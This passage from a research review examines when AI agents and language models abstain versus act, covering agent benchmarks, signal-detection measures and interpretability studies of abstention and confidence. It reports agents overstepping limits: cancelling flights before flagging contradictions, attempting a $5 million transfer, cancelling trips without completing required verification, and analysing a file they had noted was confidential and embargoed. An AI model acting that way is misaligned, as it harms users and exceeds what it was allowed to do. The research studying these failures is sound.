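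Liu and colleagues conclude that abstaining is largely independent of skill at completing tasks. Within each model, they correlated passing the should-act version of a task with passing its paired should-abstain version, and the correlation averaged −0.10 across models. But skill could still help with abstaining. If certain tasks make a model especially inclined to act, it will tend to pass the should-act version and fail the other, which lowers the correlation even if understanding the task helps with both.

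To separate a model's ability to tell the two kinds of task apart from its general inclination to act, the researchers borrowed two measures from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of should-abstain tasks on which the judge says the model abstained, and *F* the same share for should-act tasks. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

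*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means that the model is better at telling when to abstain, and a higher *c* means that it leans further towards acting. A model that abstains on 80% of the tasks where it should and 20% of those where it shouldn't has a *d*′ of 1.68 and a *c* of 0. A model with rates of 60% and 8% has almost the same *d*′, 1.66, but a *c* of 0.58.

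GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, two of the real models, differ in much this way. Their values of *d*′ are similar (1.78 and 1.73), but *c* is 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 0.01 for Opus 4.7. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, *d*′ barely changed while *c* rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Training that rewards action might produce such a change. The values of *d*′ also qualify the claim of independence, because better models seem to discriminate better, even if some also lean further towards acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the leading models in the test from their companies, have the three highest values, and the much older GPT-4o has the lowest.

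Under the threshold rule, an agent should need more confidence before taking an action that would do more harm if it were wrong. The models showed little sign of following this rule. They passed 58.5% of the should-abstain tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that required only a report. But the comparison is rough, because "changing something" includes both saving a text file and wiring money, and a false report can also do harm.

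The researchers gave three of the models a stricter instruction to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. Paired accuracy rose sharply for two of them, from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it now passed only 56.4% of the should-act tasks. The researchers knew the eight scenarios when they wrote the instruction, so these scores are somewhat inflated. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash beat the main experiment's best score of 59.5%, which shows that score is not a fixed ceiling for these models.

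The main experiment ran each task only once. The 95% confidence interval for a model's paired accuracy is about ±5.5 points, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better. When the team ran GPT-5.5 three times, its overall score stayed between 52.6% and 55.1%, but its result changed on 16% of the should-abstain tasks. The environments are also synthetic. Language models wrote them, and only the agent changes anything in them, whereas in a real booking system other customers make changes too.

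The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested, but it doesn't seem to have favoured its own family. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 196 of 200 responses, and judges from two other families gave GPT-5.5 similar scores. Deciding which response is correct is a more serious difficulty. One task where the agent is supposed to abstain asks it to "finalize" a draft email, which could mean saving it or sending it, and reasonable people might disagree about whether the agent should ask which. No human baseline shows how a careful person would score.

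### Acting first and abstaining afterwards

In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the requirements for the new booking contradict each other. The agent has all the information it needs to notice this before it calls a tool. Seven models cancelled the flight before they noticed the contradiction and told the user about it. The final message looks like sensible caution on its own, but by then the user has lost the original flight and has no replacement. This is the hotel mistake from the introduction, except that the agent could have avoided it without a search.

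Liu and colleagues call this *post-hoc abstention*. They found it in 115 runs, or 2.6% of all attempts at should-abstain tasks. It was more common in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, occurring in 10.1% and 8.6% of runs where the task involved changing something. In another 19.7% of attempts, the agent neither held back nor said anything was wrong, and in 17.8% it didn't make the critical call but didn't explain why.

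The tool log can also make an agent look more careful than it was. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from an account that held $4,825.33, and only the lack of funds stopped them.

For tasks in which the reason to stop appears during execution, the team located the tool result where it first appeared. In 74% of failures, the agent carried on after the reason had appeared. In 23%, it never reached the relevant information, and in 3%, it acted before the reason appeared. The researchers interpret the cases where the agent carried on as mostly failures to comply with a warning rather than failures to notice it.

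Some of the team's own cases fit that interpretation. GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and embargoed, then analysed it anyway. But text can appear in a tool result without the model recognising what it implies. In another task, a location log put the user in two places about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes, supposedly on foot. None of the models in that case study worked out that this was impossible, but the team's rule still counted them as having "observed" the conflict.

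### Agents that judge their evidence and ignore the verdict

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' assessments of their evidence separately from their actions. Unlike in the cases above, the wasteful behavior is continuing to search, and the alternative is answering from memory. The study still tests whether an agent's assessment governs its next action.

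The agents answered questions that required combining two facts. They had a tool for searching ten paragraphs and could take up to eight actions. The researchers could make the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so the exchange couldn't influence its search.

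When the tool was failing, the agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after calling five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

The basic prompt didn't mention that the agents' searches would run out, so continuing might have been reasonable. The researchers therefore stated the budget and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. The three smallest models then did answer, but mostly with their last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, those answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, so the agents were responding to the deadline and not to the failing tool.

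Comparing agents at the same step makes the same point more precisely. Zhang and colleagues compared cases where an agent had judged every result so far useless with cases where it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that acts on accumulated bad evidence should be more likely to stop and answer in the first case, but the four open models' probability of doing so was 0.02 to 0.11 lower. This could be because having a useful result is a good reason to answer. But in an exploratory analysis that accounted for this, each additional result judged useless still lowered the smaller models' probability of answering slightly, by 0.01 to 0.02.

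Showing the smaller models a running count of their useless verdicts didn't make them stop based on that count. Taking the decision away from the model worked for every model. The researchers programmed the *harness*, the software that runs the model and passes its commands to the tools, to permit only a final answer after five useless verdicts in a row. With this limit, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success across conditions in which the tool worked, failed or recovered rose from 0.501 to 0.598. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence.

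These agents resemble the hypothetical model that makes an accurate estimate but doesn't use it when writing. Because the next search might succeed even if the last one failed, the team also asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they kept searching and if they answered now. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, so a mistaken belief in the value of searching can't fully explain its behaviour. However, the failed searches were artificially easy to recognise. When the useless paragraphs were on the right topic, the agents judged them less accurately, but the gap between their judgements and their actions remained.

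### Acting without the decisive evidence

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, examined whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act. The models they tested include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than any Liu and colleagues ran, although scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge. It should first confirm that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. If it refunds the right amount without checking both, it fails, even if the refund turns out to be justified.

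The benchmark has 656 cases, and a program scores them from the tool log without a language model as judge. In some cases the model only has to say whether a proposed action should go ahead. In others the agent must investigate, and the correct outcome is either to carry out one action or to do nothing. The table gives average percentages over three runs, with each model run in the harness associated with its family.

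| Model | Judged a proposed action correctly | Investigated, then correctly did nothing | Investigated, then took the right action | Acted before the evidence was complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 37.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 66.9 |

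The last column counts only single-action cases in which the agent tried to act. The first column is based on different cases from the others, which could explain part of the gap. But when Lin and colleagues had three agents both judge and act on the same cases, the agents judged the action correctly at least 95% of the time and completed the task at most 52% of the time. Judging is easier in one respect, because a written case gives the model the relevant facts, whereas an agent must realise that it needs to look for them.

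The researchers then removed one decisive record from each of 43 cases. Three agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often as a result, but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of cases. They rarely failed to look for the missing record. In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action, the agent called the affected tool at some point, though not necessarily before acting.

The agents acted less often when the person making the request falsely claimed that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each acted in 6 of the 43 cases, down from 23, and GLM-5.2 went from 20 to 10. The claim may have drawn the agents' attention to a gap they would otherwise have overlooked. An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect, though a modest effect would be hard to detect with so few cases.

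### Why the agents went ahead

In another task from Liu and colleagues, the agent may cancel a trip only if it verifies the traveller, but the verification tool always returns an error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times and then cancelled. Claude Haiku 4.5 cancelled after getting the error, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cancelled without trying the tool. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the user's account instead, treated that as verification, and cancelled.

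The same cancellation could have come from different internal states, as can the same wrong answer to a quiz. Opus 4.7 may have been confident that it had the right traveller, whereas GPT-5.5's repeated attempts suggest that it registered that the check mattered and cancelled anyway.

*d*′ and *c* don't show why a model acts when it should abstain, because they summarise choices over many tasks. A high *c* could mean that the model demands strong grounds before abstaining, or that it consistently underestimates the risk of going ahead. The success of stricter instructions doesn't show why either, since they might lower the bar for abstaining or simply make the model look for contradictions. All three teams worked from what the agents wrote and did. Lin and colleagues note that a record of the information available to an agent doesn't establish what the model relied on.

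To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure the agent's confidence just before it cancels. Early attempts to do this inside agents include probes of tool-call decisions and measures of whether a model's activations have settled.

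## Features and circuits for known and unknown entities

The most detailed accounts of how a model abstains concern questions about a single fact, such as which sport somebody plays, and none involves an agent. Researchers call the person, film or place in such a question an *entity*. A model that has learned nothing about an entity should usually abstain, so several teams have looked inside models for a signal that separates familiar from unfamiliar names, and for the parts of the network that turn this signal into "I don't know".

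### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 for several facts about each one. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

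They then ran the models' activations through publicly available sparse autoencoders, which cover every layer of Gemma 2. For each feature, they recorded how often it was active on the last token of an entity's name. Its separation score for unknown entities is

*s* = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.75 for unknown entities. The score for known entities subtracts the unknown rate from the known rate instead. A feature might respond only to obscure films, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the top one. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens.

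The best features were active almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities. In the smaller model, scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. The chosen known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature was also active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player with an ordinary name, so it doesn't only detect odd spellings.

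The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which only predicts text. The chat version, which Google trained further to answer users, sometimes abstains. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown entities while steering it with each feature. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model abstain almost every time, and made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they added the known-entity feature instead, the model abstained slightly less often and invented an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

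These pushes were very strong, about twice the size of the residual stream, whereas Kumaran and colleagues' confidence vector was never more than 6% of that size. The researchers also ran a test that is more convincing about ordinary behaviour, in which they edited the model's weights so that no component could write in the direction of the unknown-entity feature. Abstentions fell sharply, so the unedited model seems to rely on that direction when it abstains. The direction already existed in the base model, so later training probably connected it to a new behaviour.

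### What the features do to recall

The same features changed how the model retrieved facts. Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. When Gemma 2 recalls who recorded a song, early heads gather information from the whole title into its last token. Later heads copy facts from that token to the end of the prompt, where the answer will begin.

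Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known-entity feature increased it.

The steering results are harder to interpret because the unknown-entity feature seems to change the evidence available to the model, not just its threshold for answering. A head that attends less to "Michael Jordan" copies less information about him, so the steered model may abstain partly because it can no longer retrieve the answer.

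When asked whether it was sure it knew each entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to known names weakened this tendency, and adding the known-entity feature to unknown names strengthened it slightly. The features therefore have some influence on the model's reports about its knowledge, but those reports were already unreliable.

### A default of "can't answer" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

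Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million sparse features in place of the MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram showing which features raised or lowered the activity of others in producing the output. They removed weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

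One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't know. When the researchers gave the model only the start of a sentence to complete, it wrote "Pickleball". When they put the question as a user's message to an assistant, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. They explain the difference in these steps:

1. The conversation format activates features that respond to almost any message to the assistant. These activate a group of "can't answer" features.
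2. The tokens of the name, along with a feature for first names in general, activate "unfamiliar name" features, which make the "can't answer" features more active still.
3. Meanwhile, features related to sport make the model more likely to name one.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.
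5. The model then writes "Basketball". Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features for Batkin, so the model apologises.

On this account, the model doesn't need to detect its own ignorance. It abstains unless it recognises something.

The researchers tested the account by turning groups of features up or down in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The table includes a second pair of prompts, each a request for a paper by a particular researcher.

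| Question about | Change to the features | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | None | Apologises and gives no answer |
| Michael Batkin's sport | "Known answer" and "known entity" turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | None | "Basketball" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Known answer" turned down | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
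| Michael Jordan's sport | "Unfamiliar name" turned up | Does not abstain |
| A paper by Josh Batson | None | Writes that it can't confidently name one |
| A paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" turned up | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | Names a paper he did not write |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" and "known entity" turned down a long way | Abstains |

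Most of these results fit, but turning up the "unfamiliar name" features in Haiku wasn't enough to make it abstain about Jordan, though it should have made abstaining more likely. In Gemma 2, the corresponding intervention made the model abstain about a famous player. The two models may use different circuits, or the features in Haiku may be only part of what signals an unfamiliar name. Lindsey and colleagues also had to push the features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

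### Familiar names and missing facts

This mechanism can fail, as it did on the Karpathy question. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The model abstained when asked about Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's less famous co-authors.

Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised his name, which suppressed the "can't answer" features even though it didn't know any of his papers. It then started to answer and made a plausible guess. The model abstained when they turned the "known" features down, which supports this explanation, but this is one example.

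The threshold rule requires the probability that a particular answer is right. Recognising a name can't provide this, because the probability varies between questions about the same person. A model might be almost certain to name Jordan's sport correctly and almost certain to get his childhood shoe size wrong, though his name is equally familiar in both questions. Ferrando and colleagues' labels have the same limitation. A film counts as known if the model gets its director and genre right, even if it gets the running time and screenwriter wrong.

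Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, wrote 784 questions for three small models. They included 153 about little-known facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B got about two-thirds of these wrong and never abstained. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. The date seems to affect whether the model abstains more than its chance of being right does. But the date can't be the only trigger, because the model also gave wrong answers to many of the recent questions.

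Some features can help predict errors. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that an older Gemma chat model had answered rather than abstained on. They searched for features whose activity just before the answer began differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a statement that a fire's cause is still under investigation. This feature is closer to a measure of confidence than name recognition is, but the model still answered all of these questions.

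Again, part of that score may reflect how hard a question looks. When Kazei checked for this with the 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's activations predicted its right answers at most 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did. On two standard sets of trivia questions, Llama 3.2 3B's activations beat prompt features by 21 to 25 points. A larger Qwen model did only slightly better than the small one, so model size doesn't explain the gap. Some models apparently carry much more information than others about whether they will answer correctly.

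Name recognition is even less useful for an agent. A booking assistant may know a lot about a famous hotel but not whether it has a free room tonight. None of the eight reasons for holding back in Liu and colleagues' agent tasks depends on whether a name is familiar.

### Whether uncertainty and recall use the same parts

A model might estimate its chance of being right in separate parts of the network that check its recall, or the estimate might be a by-product of recall itself. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *SCIURus*, using eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question, then trained a linear probe on the model's last-layer activations to predict the share that were right. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they left the model unchanged, so the probe could use only information already in the activations.

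The researchers then ran each question in three ways. The first run was normal. In the second, they blanked out the entity's name. In the third, they blanked it out again but restored the activations from the normal run at one place in the network. Let *m* be the probability of the right answer and *q* the probe's confidence. If recall and uncertainty depend on the same parts, restoring any one place should bring back the same proportion of both:

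(*m* restored − *m* blanked) / (*m* normal − *m* blanked) = (*q* restored − *q* blanked) / (*q* normal − *q* blanked)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.1 without the name. If restoring one layer raises that probability to 0.5, the probe's confidence should also recover half of its drop. Across 100 questions, this prediction fitted well for most combinations of model and question, with an R² above 0.6.

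The team also switched off whole attention or MLP layers, one at a time. Layers that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for the probe's confidence. This relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but weaker than in the first experiment, with a median R² of 0.33. Switching off random groups of layers gave the same general result.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that recalling facts and representing uncertainty use largely, though not entirely, the same parts of a model. This is compatible with the rat experiments, where choosing and acting on confidence were separable, because the probe measures a model's confidence, not how the model uses it. A model could recall facts and represent its uncertainty in the same layers but use other parts to decide whether to abstain.

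The method is also coarse, since it would count two separate features in one layer as the same part. The first experiment left out questions where the right answer had a probability of 5% or less, because there was no correct recall to trace. This removed the confident errors, where an independent check would be most useful. One model, for example, was confidently wrong about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays. The researchers suggest that in some cases like this, the probe may follow the path that leads to the wrong answer. If confidence comes mostly from recall, a strong but mistaken memory will produce high confidence.

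### From uncertainty to abstention

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice to abstain itself. They gave ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with documents that lacked the answer. Just before each response, the researchers took the model's score for the likeliest token that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the likeliest token that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". This margin is positive when the model favors answering, and its sign matched what the models went on to write 97.6% of the time.

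The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but on average it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models therefore had some information that a question was unanswerable, but often too little of it reached the output to make them abstain.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could split the margin into a contribution from each attention head and MLP. Through the first 80% of the layers, the contributions favoured answering, whether or not the model eventually abstained. After that, they turned sharply towards abstention when the model correctly abstained, but when it wrongly answered, they kept building towards an answer until about 90% of the way through. Nguyen and colleagues describe abstention as a late correction that is often too weak to undo the earlier build-up.

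To find the components responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. A median of 5.2% of components mattered. The method sorts these components by whether they help separate the two kinds of question, not by the direction in which they push, so the paper's names for the two groups, "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting", are misleading. When they removed the "commitment-promoting" components, 31.7% of choices switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. The AUROC of the margin fell by 0.17, compared with about 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. The model seems to rely on these components to distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

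A small classifier trained on the contributions of these components was right about whether to answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. It also cut the rate of abstaining on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier trained on randomly chosen components did no better than the margin, so the chosen components carry information that is lost when the model adds all the contributions together. The approach also worked on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, where it raised accuracy on new datasets by 6.3 points on average, but the results on timing and removal come from the smaller models.

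The study covers only unanswerable questions, but a question about a real paper by Karpathy has an answer. A model could be very good at detecting missing information and still rely on incorrectly recalled information.

### Which behaviour is the default

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to abstain unless it recognises something. The models Nguyen and colleagues studied mostly leaned towards answering until late in the network. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B also attempts an answer unless something triggers abstention. Kazei searched an autoencoder's 32,768 features and found several that mark abstention, including one for the "As" in "As of my knowledge cutoff", but no comparable feature that marks an invented answer.

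Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku. Of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly, it abstained on 97.5%, compared with about a third for Qwen3-1.7B. The two models had almost the same overall accuracy, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them to respond, not from how much they know. The same internal sign can therefore mean different things in different models. The lack of a recognition signal predicts abstention in Haiku, while the lack of an abstention signal in Qwen3-1.7B predicts an answer, which may well be wrong.

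A feature that is active whenever a model abstains may not control the decision to abstain. The "As" feature in Qwen3-1.7B appears to control only the first word of the reply. It was active on every abstention, but also on 49% of the model's wrong answers. When Kazei added the feature on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the most likely first token always became the start of an abstention. Yet only about a third of the replies ended as abstentions, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, had the same effect.

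That result also bears on the interventions by Nguyen and colleagues, who used the margin at the first token to judge whether a choice had switched. The margin predicts well what an undisturbed model will write, but it may be less reliable after researchers have pushed the model towards a particular opening.

### What sparse features and attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The graphs also describe the replacement model, which doesn't reproduce Claude 3.5 Haiku exactly. The researchers fill the gaps with uninterpretable *error nodes*, which stand for whatever the features fail to capture. They partly checked the graphs by intervening on the real model, and they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

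The graphs also take the attention patterns from the original model as given and don't explain what produced them. This matters here because, in Gemma 2, the features for known and unknown entities changed how much later heads attended to a name. If name recognition works partly through attention in Haiku too, these graphs couldn't show it.

The autoencoder Kazei used explains only about half the variance in the activations it was applied to, and its developers trained it on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, not the chat version. An autoencoder may also spread one concept over several features. The failure to find a feature for invented answers is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such signal, since the signal could lie in the variance the autoencoder doesn't explain.

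## Steering a model's confidence to change how often it abstains

Kumaran and colleagues measured how confident models were in particular answers and tested whether that confidence controls abstention. Name recognition can't provide this kind of confidence. The models answered multiple-choice questions and did not act as agents.

The researchers started from SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used, and had a small Gemma model write three wrong options for each question. For a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the wrong options range from a plausible name, Kazuo Tanaka, to "Golden Gate". Four models answered about 1,000 of these questions, first with only the four options and then with a fifth option for abstaining. The researchers then steered one of the models with the fifth option available. Finally, they told all four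 models how confident to be before answering.

### The confidence at which GPT-4o abstains

When GPT-4o had to choose one of four options, it was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded its log-probability confidence in each choice, then added a fifth option, which was to abstain. GPT-4o then abstained on 56.6% of the same questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered.

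That is a small gain for skipping more than half the questions. Comparing the two runs suggests that GPT-4o would have got roughly 60% of the skipped questions right. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, it would have scored better by answering them.

To estimate GPT-4o's abstention threshold, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its choices. In simplified form,

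P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((*C* − *T*)/*τ*))

Here *C* is the model's confidence in per cent, *T* is the *indifference point*, at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and *τ* is the *policy temperature*, which sets how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, the reported indifference point is about 77% and the reported policy temperature is 20 points. At 57% confidence, the exponent is −1 and the formula gives a 73% chance of abstaining. At 97%, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 27%. An ideal chooser with a 77% threshold would always abstain at 57% confidence and always answer at 97%.

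The slope of this curve is better established than its position. Using the published coefficients for a fit on confidence alone (intercept 2.746, slope −4.871), the indifference point is about 56%, not 77%.

The other models had similar slopes but quite different indifference points. Their accuracy doesn't explain how often they abstained, since DeepSeek abstained almost twice as often as Qwen but was only slightly more accurate.

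| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |

These thresholds also depend on the prompt, which strongly encouraged abstention. The researchers warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, told it to choose option 5 if it saw no clearly correct one, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question did have a correct answer, but a model may have chosen option 5 either because it was unsure or because it judged all four options wrong. Even so, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Their finding that confidence predicts abstention in every model therefore covers only models that abstained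 fairly often.

### What else predicts abstention

The researchers tested whether GPT-4o skipped questions because they looked hard, regardless of its confidence in its own answer. They measured how often it got each question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled and how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and they summarised the question's wording and topic as ten numbers. Confidence had about ten times as much effect on whether GPT-4o skipped a question as any of these measures.

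Even so, confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means the fit is no better than assuming a constant abstention rate and 1 means a perfect fit. Adding the other predictors raised this to 0.153.

Verbal confidence accounted for some of the remaining variation in abstention. After each forced choice, the researchers showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For GPT-4o, these ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.546 compared with 0.746 for log-probability confidence. Yet adding them raised the pseudo-R² for abstention from 0.153 to 0.215, and they improved the predictions for the other three models too. Evidently, a signal can help predict whether a model will answer even when it is a poor predictor of whether the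 answer is right. This may be because verbal confidence partly reflects whether the model will stand by its answer.

The researchers recorded Gemma's activations just before the forced choice, when the model had read the options but couldn't abstain. Even after accounting for both kinds of confidence, they could use these activations to predict whether Gemma would abstain in the later run, with an AUROC of 0.77. They leave open what extra information the activations contain, but it doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers were right. When they trained a probe to predict correctness and removed the part of its score that the confidence measures explained, the rest predicted abstention no better than chance.

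### Steering Gemma 3 towards and away from answering

To test whether confidence causes abstention, which correlations like these can't establish, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, because they had no access to GPT-4o's activations. They used the confidence vector built from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, ranked by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of abstaining. They recorded activations at the last token of prompts that allowed abstaining. They also balanced the two groups so that each of the options 1 to 4 was about equally common, because the vector might otherwise have encoded the option number. Then they added or subtracted the scaled vector at one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 new questions, again with the option to abstain.

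The vector had its greatest effect around layer 31 of 62. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the new questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. It fell almost linearly between these two settings.

Steering Gemma from the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. For every 100 questions, the high-confidence setting produced about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and errors aren't penalized, the extra answers are worth having, but if each error loses three points, they lower the total score by about 58 points.

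The researchers compared steering with leaving the model alone, not with adding random vectors of the same length. General damage to the network is still an unlikely explanation for the effect, because the added vector was small and reversing it reversed the effect. But without the random vectors, it is hard to judge how much the effect depends on this particular direction.

### Splitting the effect between confidence and policy

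The vector could have changed Gemma's confidence or the threshold that Gemma applied to that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through each of several intermediate variables.

Their first mediator is meant to capture confidence. It is the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining, both compared with the same question unsteered:

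*M*₁ = Δ*C*(best answer) − Δ*C*(abstain)

The second mediator, *M*₂, is meant to capture *policy*, the rule that maps confidence to a choice. The researchers fitted two curves relating the probability of the best answer to abstention, one without steering and one with it. For each steered trial, *M*₂ is the difference between the curves at that trial's confidence. If the model abstains less often at the same confidence when steered, the policy has shifted.

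Each path's contribution is the effect of steering on its mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on abstention. In total, each unit of steering strength lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82. The confidence path accounted for 0.55 of that reduction (67.1%) and the policy path for 0.22 (26.2%). Adjusting for question difficulty raised the confidence path's share slightly, to 71.0%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by redistributing confidence and leaves the policy largely unchanged.

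A direct effect of −0.32, or 39% of the total, remains after accounting for both mediators. This share and the two mediators' shares add up to more than 100% because the logistic model isn't linear.

### Telling models how confident to be

The last experiment changed the threshold through instructions instead of steering. The prompt told each model to estimate, without writing it down, the chance that its answer was right. The model should answer if that chance was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for help. The stated thresholds ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

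GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it didn't follow the rule closely. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the stated threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

*T*₅₀ = −97.6 + 1.80 × *C*

A model that followed the rule exactly would have *T*₅₀ = *C*. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, its *T*₅₀ was about 46%, so it abstained half the time when the prompt required about 46% confidence. At the same 80% confidence, the fitted curve gives about a 73% chance of abstaining when the prompt requires 77%, although the model should answer because its confidence is above the requirement.

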